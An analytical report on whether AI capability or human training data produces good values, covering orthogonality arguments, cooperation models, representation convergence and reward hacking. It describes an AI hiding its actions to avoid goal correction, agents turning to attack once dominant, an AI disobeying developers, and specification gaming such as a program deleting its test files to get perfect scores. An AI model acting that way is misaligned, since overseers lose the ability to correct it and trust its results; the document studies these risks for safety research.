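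Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis cannot support the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, the wide-ranging kind that people have.

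A chess program has only instrumental intelligence. It has no information about anything beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. That requires considering what is relevant outside the game. People who can do this can also ask whether winning is worthwhile. An adult playing against a small child may decide to lose, because the point is for both to enjoy themselves. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI able to work out that killing everyone would help it win at Go could never work out that some things matter more than Go.

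Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such an AI could consider the thought and reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. An agent deciding whether to change its goal can judge only by the goal it already has. An AI that wants paperclips would ask whether caring about ecosystems would lead to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, so the AI would keep its goal.

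On this account, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, unless some standard of "better" exists that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. According to Häggström, this exception would require that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them (a strong form of internalism). He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that his defence is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable goal like making paperclips.

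Many philosophers accept some of this argument's premises. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 per cent, but realism is only one of the argument's premises.

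Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. A professor might write excellent ethics papers and give sound advice, but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. If an AI wrote that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would likewise conclude only that it had not made a genuine moral judgment. This seems to me to be what most internalists mean, and it removes much of the argument's force, because internalism then affects only how we describe the AI's state of mind and doesn't help us predict what the AI will do.

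The remaining claim is that the learning which produces high general intelligence also tends to produce moral concern. Dung discusses a version from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that responding well to evidence and responding well to other people's interests may have a common root, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other. Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great 20th-century scientists supported Nazi Germany, although Werner Heisenberg is a striking exception. But those scientists all grew up among other people and learned from them, so their example can't show what intelligence does by itself.

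Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from intelligence without assuming moral realism. He starts from the difficulty of stating a goal completely. For example, a goal of maximising paperclips leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody is left to use. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is. Petersen thinks it would look for the version of the goal that fits best with its beliefs and its other aims.

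A coherent plan also has to fit with the aims of the agent's future selves. Software is so easy to copy and alter that no sharp line separates a future self from a descendant. Petersen argued that the AI would also treat its designers' purposes as continuous with its own, and he then extended the argument to everyone else. On this account, an AI designed to make paperclips would make a sensible number of useful ones. The extension to everyone else is the weakest step, since an agent could regard all its copies as itself and still regard strangers as obstacles. Petersen put the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and his argument excluded agents whose goals are simple enough to specify in advance.

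AlphaZero's goal is extremely simple, so Petersen's argument doesn't apply to it. The argument from moral truth doesn't apply either. A Go program receives the positions of stones on a board, and nothing in that input concerns suffering or promises. If there are moral facts, the program can't learn them, and its indifference to them isn't evidence that a more widely informed agent would be indifferent too. On that argument, an agent's values should improve only once it understands that others can be harmed and can reflect on its own aims. A fair test would need an agent that could do both without having learned from people, and the game-playing and evolved agents in the contrast class are far from that.

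Existing agents offer some indirect evidence. Dung points out that developers can train a reinforcement learner to excel at almost any reward function, even a pointless one, so skill and goal seem to vary independently. He leaves open whether this would still be true of an agent that could solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. Perhaps only some rewards can produce that much ability.

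Language models can consider moral questions, though they learned about them from human writing. If models were discovering moral truths, the most capable ones should move away from human opinion wherever it is mistaken, which imitation does not predict. Takemoto's larger models instead moved towards human judgments, including those based on social status, which a model that had discovered the moral truth would presumably not do. Such a model might also disobey its developers. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts this consequence, holding that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

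### Cooperation that pays

If treating others badly leaves an agent worse off, it has a reason to treat them well even if it knows no moral truths. *Eigenism* (2026) describes morality as a set of principles that sustain cooperation among agents whose interests partly overlap. Rules that apply equally to everyone attract wide support, so different societies may settle on similar ones. Capable AI agents might arrive at something like human morality because they face the same problem of cooperation that people do.

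The prisoner's dilemma shows how self-interest can produce cooperation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, cheating pays more whatever the other player does. But suppose they play indefinitely, and each will stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. Cooperation then pays if

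3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. The left side is the value of 3 points in every round. The right side is the value of 5 points now and 1 point in every later round. The condition holds when γ is at least 0.5, so a selfish agent that cares enough about the future will cooperate, provided it can foresee the retaliation. This is where capability helps.

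*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) considers a friendlier game, in which mutual cooperation leaves each side better off than dominating the other would. Even in a single round, a player then does best by cooperating if they expect cooperation, but by cheating if they expect to be cheated. Two very intelligent players who distrust each other can therefore remain stuck cheating.

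The need to be trusted might give an agent a reason to change its values as well as its behaviour. Bostrom noted that an agent could miss out on good deals if others doubted its word. It might therefore make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify that it had done so. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, arguing that an AI in a competitive world might rewrite its goals to become better at bargaining and cooperating, and that its intelligence would influence which goals it ended up with. This strategy only works if others can at least partly observe the AI's goals.

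The new goals need not be good, though. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which can read the paperclip maximiser's code, orders the maximiser to start caring about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It ends up caring about ecosystems only because the stronger AI wanted it to, and the same reasoning would have led it to adopt a goal of making staples if the stronger AI had wanted that instead.

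Cooperation that an agent chooses because it pays will also end when it stops paying. Suppose that cooperating is worth C to an agent, winning a fight is worth W and losing one is worth L, and that it would win with probability p. Attacking pays more if

pW + (1 − p)L > C

With C = 3, W = 10 and L = 0, the agent does better by attacking once its chance of winning, p, exceeds 30 per cent. That chance depends on how capable the agent is compared with its rivals. If every agent improves equally, p may not change at all, but if one gets far ahead, it would now attack by the same reasoning that kept it peaceful.

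*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) suggests reducing the danger by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly promising to narrow the gap between what they gain from cooperation and from successful aggression. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and concludes that the idea predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea are too weak to support the conclusion that AI will seek power over humanity. If Thorstad is right, an agent that could win a fight may often have no reason to start one, which would make a strong agent less dangerous without giving it a reason to help anyone.

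An agent that adopts a promise as a final goal could keep it even after the promise stops benefiting the agent. But an agent that expected to become dominant would have reason not to make such a promise, or to write an exception into it. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider whether intelligence could lead to benevolence through direct self-interest, lasting benevolent dispositions, or coming to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each route insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it.

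If the strategic argument is right, more capable agents trained without human data will cooperate more when they meet repeatedly, can retaliate and have roughly equal power. The argument predicts less cooperation when one agent can overpower the rest. AlphaZero can't show either effect, because one chess player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. But researchers also train agents in games where the players' interests partly overlap, so they can test this argument on today's agents much more directly than the argument from moral truth. Even if the tests clearly supported it, the strategic argument would explain only part of human morality, since people also care about infants and animals that can't repay them or retaliate.

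### Shared pictures of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input. To compare two networks, the researchers gave both the same items, for example as photographs to one and as captions to the other. For each item, they found the k other items with the closest representations in each network and measured how much the two sets overlapped. A score of 1 would mean that the two sets were identical for every item.

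Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar internal representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more like those of vision models, even though one group had learned from words and the other from images. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They propose that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data.

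People's values are part of that reality. An agent that had to predict traffic, markets or family life would do better if it represented what people want, even if nobody trained it to act as they do. This goes beyond what Huh and colleagues claim. If it is right, a sufficiently capable agent trained on many tasks in a world with people in it should form an accurate picture of human values without imitating anyone. It would still need to observe people or something they had made. Huh and colleagues accept that networks cannot converge when their inputs contain different information, and they doubt that an image could convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". An agent that had only seen Go boards could not learn what people care about.

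They also restrict their argument to systems trained to do well at many tasks, since a specialized system may find shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world. The argument therefore doesn't cover most of today's agents trained without human data. AlphaZero rediscovered popular human openings, which is a kind of convergence, but only within chess.

The evidence for convergence is uncertain. The match between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs similarly but reasoned differently. On another similarity measure, the trained models scored 0.612 and untrained networks scored 0.864, so much of the resemblance seems to come from the networks' common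 design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that such measures can't establish what a representation is about. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored the hypothesis for networks that predict the effects of actions, which an agent trained without human data would be most likely to use.

Agents that agreed perfectly about the world could still have different goals. If a programmer reversed one sign in AlphaZero, so that it chose positions its network rated as bad, it would use the same network and the same knowledge of chess to try to lose. An accurate model of what people want is just as useful for manipulating them as for helping them.

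Shared representations could still make good goals easier to instil. If a network already has a clear concept of what people value, developers may need only a little training to connect its behaviour to that concept, whereas a weaker network may lack the concept. Capability would then contribute to the coupling in language models, because more capable models would be easier to train to behave well. But a developer who wanted a deceptive model could use the same concept, so whether a model's values improved would depend on what its training rewarded.

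## The case that the two groups differ in too much

Byrnes can point to AlphaZero as a very capable system with no sign of humane aims, and his opponents can answer that a board-game program never had the chance to acquire any. On a third view, AlphaZero supports neither side, because a chatbot differs from it in many ways besides having learned from human writing, and several of those differences could affect values just as much.

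### Five things that change at once

Suppose that a system's score for good values, V, depends on five inputs:

V = f(D, C, R, E, P)

D stands for human data, C for capability, R for the reward that the system earns by completing tasks, E for the environment it acts in, and P for later training on people's preferences. Between AlphaZero and a typical chatbot, all five change:

| Input | AlphaZero | A typical chatbot |
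|---|---|---|
| D, human data | none; it learns from games against itself | trillions of tokens, mostly of human writing |
| C, capability | superhuman at one board game per network | broad, across thousands of subjects |
| R, task reward | the result of the game under fixed rules | checks on answers and finished work, some of them faulty |
| E, environment | a board and a copy of itself | users, documents and software tools |
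| P, preference training | none | extensive |

Set each input to 0 for AlphaZero and 1 for the chatbot, and suppose for simplicity that the effects add up:

V = β₀ + β_D D + β_C C + β_R R + β_E E + β_P P

The difference between the two scores is then β_D + β_C + β_R + β_E + β_P. If the chatbot scores 8 points higher, human data might account for all 8, or preference training might account for 5 and the environment for 3. Both explanations fit perfectly, because there is one equation with five unknowns. Studying more board-game programs wouldn't help, since their inputs are nearly the same as AlphaZero's. To estimate all six coefficients, researchers would need at least six kinds of system with suitably different combinations of inputs.

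Six kinds of system would be enough only if the effects added up, and they probably don't. Training on approval mostly favours patterns a model has already learned, so P may do very little without D. If every combination can have its own effect, a full experiment needs 2⁵ = 32 kinds of system. Human data might then have a large effect for some settings of the other four inputs and no effect for others.

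However, a critic of the comparison needs to explain how each difference could plausibly affect values. Chatbots also run on newer chips than AlphaZero did, but nobody thinks this changed their values.

### How the differences could matter

"Capability" means something different in each group. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, review the method's record in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They list successes in backgammon, poker, Atari games, solving a Rubik's cube and cooling data centres. They say these are all closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and accept that such agents never progressed to the open-ended problems of the real world. A single language model, by contrast, can write poems, solve physics problems and diagnose illnesses.

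Further training makes a chess program better at chess, while it teaches a language model more about nearly everything people write about, including promises and pain. If good values come with general understanding, as Müller and Cannon's argument suggests they might, we should expect the contrast between the groups even if human data has no special moral effect. Human data would have mattered only because it was the easiest way to make a system general.

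Agents in the contrast class also tend to operate in environments without people. AlphaZero learns without human text, and its only opponent is a copy of itself, so its moves make no one worse off. But learning from experience doesn't have to exclude people. In a footnote to their chapter, Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience. A dog can learn what pleases or upsets its owner without ever imitating a sentence. Dogs also have instincts that breeders selected over many generations, so they aren't a clean case, but they show that an agent can learn from people without learning from human text.

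Language may matter in its own right. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that an AI's objectives can't robustly match people's values without linguistic communication. He treats matching values as a coordination problem. Because words combine into new sentences, people can tell each other what they want as precisely as they need to. They can also report what somebody did last year in another town, which helps because some kinds of cooperation last only if people reliably know one another's reputations. Parents use language to pass on subtle norms to children, whom they only partly control and who may start out with quite different values.

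AlphaZero's designers had no such channel and could influence it only through the rules, the reward and the design of the program. LaCroix also makes a weaker claim, that language is very useful for matching values even if it isn't necessary, and this is enough to make language a confound. An agent that invented a language without any human data would help to separate the influence of language from that of human data, although people might not be able to understand the language.

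An agent's available actions limit which values it can show. AlphaZero can choose only legal moves, and none of them is a lie, an apology or a refusal. If it could also send its opponent a message that either warned about an undefended queen or falsely claimed that the queen was safe, the same program could be helpful or deceptive. This would require a channel through which its behaviour could affect someone's beliefs, but no human data. Chatbots act mainly through such a channel. Silver and Sutton call these actions "human-privileged", because the model gives text to a person and gets text back, whereas an animal deals with other animals through the same senses and muscles it uses for everything else.

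Chatbots are also trained on human approval. People rate a chatbot's answers, or pick the better of two, and training makes approved answers more likely. Silver and Sutton count these ratings as human data. This report's narrower definition excludes them, because a rating is a judgment of an answer, not an example for the model to copy. AlphaZero got no such ratings, so it missed a stage of training meant to make a system behave as people would like.

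Approval training also confuses comparisons among language models. The companies that build larger models may train them on more text and put more work into their behaviour. If D and P stand for amounts and the other inputs stay fixed, the slope that researchers measure across models is

dV/dC = ∂V/∂C + (∂V/∂D)(dD/dC) + (∂V/∂P)(dP/dC)

The first term on the right is the effect of capability alone. The other two are the effects of the extra text and extra preference training that come with greater capability. OpenAI's work on safety, for example, belongs in the last term. A positive slope across commercial models could therefore appear even if capability had no effect of its own.

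Some of the differences may work against the chatbot. AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers wanted, while the checks used to train chatbots on code or research tasks can be faulty and may reward cheating. If so, β_R is negative, and the observed gap understates what the other inputs contribute. A critic who lists confounds therefore can't assume that removing them would shrink the effect of human data.

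A defender of the human-data explanation also has a good reply to part of this list. Chatbots have language and broad knowledge because they learned from human text. If that text improves their values by giving them language, then language is part of how human data has its effect, not a competing explanation. Similarly, if exercise prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, exercise is still a cause. The reply helps explain today's models but is less useful for predicting future ones. If language improves values, an agent that acquired language in some other way should be decent too, whereas Byrnes expects an agent that never imitated people to be ruthless. The reply also doesn't cover approval training, which developers add on purpose.

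### Judging words and judging conduct

Researchers assess the two groups by different methods. They often give language models written questions, as in Takemoto's study, but game-playing agents such as AlphaZero can't answer questions, so researchers judge them by what they do. Comparing the results is a bit like comparing one job applicant's interview answers with another's work record.

This could matter a lot if language models' answers are better than their conduct. The coupling appeared in Takemoto's written dilemmas but was reversed in Wang and colleagues' office scenarios, where models could act badly. The two studies also used different models and measures of capability, so the method of testing may not explain the disagreement. Still, some of the contrast between chatbots and game agents might come from comparing what chatbots say with what game agents do. It would be fairer to judge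 both by conduct, because language models can also play games, while Go programs can't answer surveys.

A program's behavior is also hard to interpret. A program that bluffs at poker misleads its opponent about its cards, but the rules allow this and the opponent expects it, so we wouldn't call the program dishonest. The same strategy in a negotiation over someone's pension might be fraud. The program's policy could be identical in both cases, and it may have no way of representing the difference between them.

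It is therefore unclear what people mean when they say that AlphaZero lacks human-like aims. In one sense its aim is familiar, since human players also want to win. But according to an account published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, an observer of a strong program might as well give up on explanations such as "it likes moving its queen", because the only good explanation for a move is that it leads to a win. So the claim may mean that these programs pursue victory without a human player's habits and preferences. This is true, but it has little to do with whether the programs are morally good or bad.

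More often, people mean that AlphaZero doesn't care about anyone. This is also true, but it is equally true of a pocket calculator. A callous person understands that somebody else is suffering and doesn't mind, whereas nothing in AlphaZero's input concerns suffering. We can call an agent indifferent to others only if it can gain by harming someone, can represent the harm, and has a way to avoid it. AlphaZero meets none of these conditions, so its score for V should be blank, because a zero would report a missing measurement as a finding.

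This objection is weaker for other AIs trained without human data. Some reward-trained and evolved agents share a world with others they can help or harm, even if those others are only simulated, so we can learn something from their behavior about how they treat others.

### The empty cell

Sorting systems by just two of the inputs, human data and breadth of capability, makes the gap in the evidence easier to see:

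| | Narrow capability | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | AlphaGo | chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude |
| No human data | AlphaZero; many evolved and reward-trained agents | no AI yet |

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first trained on human games and then improved by self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used self-play alone. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, give the two programs' ratings as about 3,700 and more than 5,000 on the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games from the difference between the players' ratings. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

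1 / (1 + 10^(1300/400)) ≈ 0.0006

or about one win in 1,800 games. Removing human data did nothing to hold back the program's strength, and it made no visible difference to its values, because neither version had values that anyone could observe. Someone who looked only at the left-hand column might conclude that human data has no effect on values at all. That would be a mistake, because a record of a Go game contains moves and says nothing about how to treat people. "Human data" covers everything from an archive of Go games to most of the internet, and only some of it could plausibly teach an agent to be kind.

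Comparing AlphaZero with a chatbot means moving diagonally across the table. Even if AlphaZero had a meaningful score, the difference would split into two parts:

V(data, general) − V(no data, narrow) = [V(data, general) − V(no data, general)] + [V(no data, general) − V(no data, narrow)]

The first bracket is the effect of human data on a general system, which is what Byrnes and his critics disagree about. The second is the effect of becoming general without human data. Nobody can calculate either, because both include the score of the missing system, a general agent that has never learned from people. Human data would account for none of the difference if that agent turned out as decent as a chatbot, and for all of it if the agent turned out no better than AlphaZero.

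No AI is broadly capable without having learned from human data, though human beings may be, depending on how we count what children learn from adults. Researchers can still study the effect of human data by training two agents on the same task and giving human examples to only one, but so far the tasks have been much narrower than a chatbot's.

### An attempt to fill it

Silver and Sutton want agents that combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. They think imitation has nearly reached its limit in fields such as mathematics and science, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. Their agents would learn continuously over months or years instead of in short conversations. They would use sensors, machines and software as well as dialogue, and would plan in whatever internal terms worked best, even if those didn't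 resemble human language.

Human text also passes on human mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent would have to do the same. Silver and Sutton's example is about physics, but morality raises a similar problem. A model trained on the writing of a slave-owning society would presumably absorb its defence of slavery. An agent trained without human data would not inherit that defence, but it would also miss every argument people have made against slavery.

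The rewards would change too. Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" when it comes from the consequences of an action. A pastry chef who approves a recipe on paper has judged it in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty has supplied a grounded reward. The authors suggest letting a second network choose which consequences count. A user who asked to get fitter might get an agent whose reward depends on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If φ stands for the settings of this reward network, the agent learns the policy

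π_φ = argmax E[Σ γᵗ r_φ(t)]

where r_φ(t) is the reward that the network computes from the measurements at step t. Meanwhile, a slower process adjusts φ to increase the user's satisfaction with what π_φ does. A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a great deal of learning from experience.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience, but he thinks this plan for its motives would fail. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines that φ consists of 100 numbers that weight 100 measurements, such as body mass index or company profits. If every setting of those numbers produces a dangerous agent, a better method for choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the plan "a 100-dimensional snake pit". An agent rewarded for fitness readings would get the most reward by forcing its user to exercise forever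 under threat of death, and a different mixture of readings would only change what it forced people to do.

Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct them. An agent that makes paperclips might see signs of human concern, and the reward could change before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people adjust the goals they set for one another, and admit that it guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when autonomous agents run for a long time, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

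Byrnes accepts that correction works well for today's agents and expects it to keep working for a while. He argues that it stops working once an agent plans well enough to anticipate it. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed brings a packed lunch, a sufficiently capable agent that expected its programmers to change its goal would plan around them, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. Rewarding only short-term results might prevent this, but it would sacrifice the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want.

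Byrnes seems right that nothing in the proposal would make an agent care about its user for the user's own sake. His claim that every setting is dangerous is harder to assess, because it assumes an agent far more capable than any that has learned this way. Even he doesn't predict that every agent in the empty cell would be ruthless, since he thinks designers could probably find an equivalent of human social instincts.

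Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to build such an agent. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. This seed round, a start-up's first major investment, was Europe's largest up to then and valued the company at $5 billion. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), also backs the company and offers the start-ups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

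The company's plan goes further than the 2025 chapter, which left room for some human data. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describe an agent that will learn everything from its own experience, from basic movements to scientific breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation. They think it could rediscover language. If the plan worked, the agent would fill the empty cell.

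Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), from another lead investor, expresses confidence in Silver's character but describes no method for finding out whether such an agent is safe. Silver told Wired in April 2026 that simulations would show how agents treat others. That is a reasonable place to begin, because a simulation could supply much of what AlphaZero lacked: others to affect, ways to help or harm them, and situations in which the agent gains by harming them.

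Choosing what to use as the others is difficult. If they are copies of the agent, the test shows how it treats its equals, which may be poor evidence of how it would treat people much weaker than itself. Simulated people that programmers write by hand will probably be too crude to stand in for real ones. Language models could play them more convincingly, but then the agent would be learning from systems trained on human text, and so indirectly from human data.

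An agent may also treat others well in a simulation because it benefits from doing so there. Byrnes warns against assuming that an agent which gains by cooperating in 95 per cent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. A good test would have to include that 5 per cent without letting the agent recognise it as a test. Sutton and Khurram Javed, who co-founded a separate company called Oak Lab, have a more general doubt about simulations. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Good conduct in a simulation would still be evidence, but weaker evidence about the situations the simulation left out.

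### Human influence without human data

People would shape much of an agent even if it never saw a human example. According to Huang and Lin, Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and somebody has to decide what that world teaches. Kahn notes that in reinforcement learning, the person who trains a model also sets its reward. People also choose the network's design and which trained agents to keep.

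Lightspeed presents Silver's career as the steady removal of human assumptions from AI. AlphaZero needed only the rules of its games, and the later MuZero learned several games without being given their rules. But people had invented those games, and the rules still determined who won. The next program on Lightspeed's list, AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, went back to using human data. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more.

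This kind of influence can determine how an agent treats others. Suppose an engineer builds two worlds that differ in one respect. In the first, food spoils overnight, and an agent that shares today usually gets a share back tomorrow. In the second, food keeps forever, and whoever has the most at the end wins. Reward training would probably produce generous agents in the first world and hoarders in the second. Neither group would have seen human data, but the engineer would have decided which was generous by choosing how quickly food spoils.

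If Ineffable's agent treated people well, that would refute the claim that only human data can make a general AI decent. But it wouldn't show that capability had made the agent decent, because its builders might have chosen a world and a reward that favoured kindness, or discarded earlier agents that lacked it. To test whether capability was the cause, they would have to train several agents to different levels of skill in the same world with the same reward, and check whether the more capable ones treated others better.

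## How agents without human data exploit misstated goals

An agent's behaviour depends largely on its reward, and the people who choose that reward often choose badly. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a reinforcement learner on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

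Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the boat as an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Byrnes cites such cases as one of his reasons for thinking that search is ruthless by default. These cases show what search can do with a bad objective, but it is less clear what they show about an agent's aims.

### Why search finds loopholes

Write R for the true reward, which measures what the designers wanted, and R̂ for the proxy reward that they used in training. If J(π, R̂) is the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect, training looks for

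π̂ = argmax J(π, R̂)

This formula doesn't include the true reward. If circling in the lagoon earns 300 points in the time it takes to earn 250 by racing, every comparison the training program makes between the two will favour circling. The program can't register circling as a failure because it has no record that the boat was supposed to finish. A human player sees the same score but knows the boat should finish, because they already know what a race is.

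The score probably looked like a good proxy because people who play the game hit targets on their way to the finish. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a definition that captures this problem. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated in the situations that some reference policy encounters. In other situations they can differ by any amount, and an agent searching for points will go there if that is where the points are. Reward hacking has occurred if the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

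J(π̂, R) < J(π_ref, R)

The problem is hard to avoid because of the geometry of rewards. For any policy, one can list how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Training therefore pushes the list in a direction set by the reward function. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, some change in behaviour will increase one reward and reduce the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can always be gamed, unless one of the two is constant. The theorem shows that a bad change exists but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, not whether the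 policy that training actually produces will be harmful or beneficial.

Some game developers want an agent to find loopholes that players would call exploits. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of NHL26, an ice hockey game. The agent earned reward for scoring goals. When the researchers ran a standard algorithm repeatedly, it kept returning to the same few solutions. Nine strategies used a snap shot and eleven used a backhand, all from similar positions.

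### Loopholes in the environment

A good reward can still produce unintended behaviour if the agent's world permits things its designers overlooked. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 if all were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents learned by self-play and got no reward for touching the objects.

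The two teams went through six stages of strategy and counterstrategy. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there, which seemed to keep the seekers out. But after 380 million rounds of training, according to Packt Hub, the seekers began to take a box to the locked ramps, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The agents moved by applying force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

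The reward matched its purpose here, because the researchers wanted the seekers to find the hiders and they did. But the researchers had overlooked how an agent could move. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, and accept that the boundary is fuzzy. The CoastRunners reward, for example, would have caused less trouble if the targets had not reappeared. In hide-and-seek, OpenAI penalised agents for going too far outside the play area. Without that penalty, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly, which kept them out of sight but defeated the purpose of the game.

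OpenAI adds that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. In the same experiment, the hide-and-seek agents also built shelters, which is behaviour people find easy to understand. Agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states pushed objects around with no obvious purpose. Neither group had human examples, so the difference came from the task.

### Four kinds of surprise from evolution

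Evolved agents provide some of the strangest cases. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for stories of artificial evolution producing results they hadn't expected. They selected 32 anecdotes and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | a high score did not mean what the researcher had in mind | creatures that fell over instead of walking |
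| Unintended debugging | agents exploited an unknown fault in software or hardware | an agent that used a bug in the game Q*bert to score nearly a million points |
| Exceeded experimenter expectations | agents found a legitimate solution that nobody had thought possible | a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows |
| Convergence with biology | agents developed something already found in nature | creatures with opposing pairs of muscles |

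In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and neural networks of simulated animals together, hoping they would walk or crawl. He measured fitness as a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and toppled over, which gave them a high speed while they fell. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to fall before he began measuring.

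In another experiment, researchers used a system called GenProg to evolve repairs for faulty computer programs. They stored the correct outputs in text files, and a candidate program scored better the closer its output came to them. After several generations, many candidates that were still broken suddenly had perfect scores. One had deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare outputs against and gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

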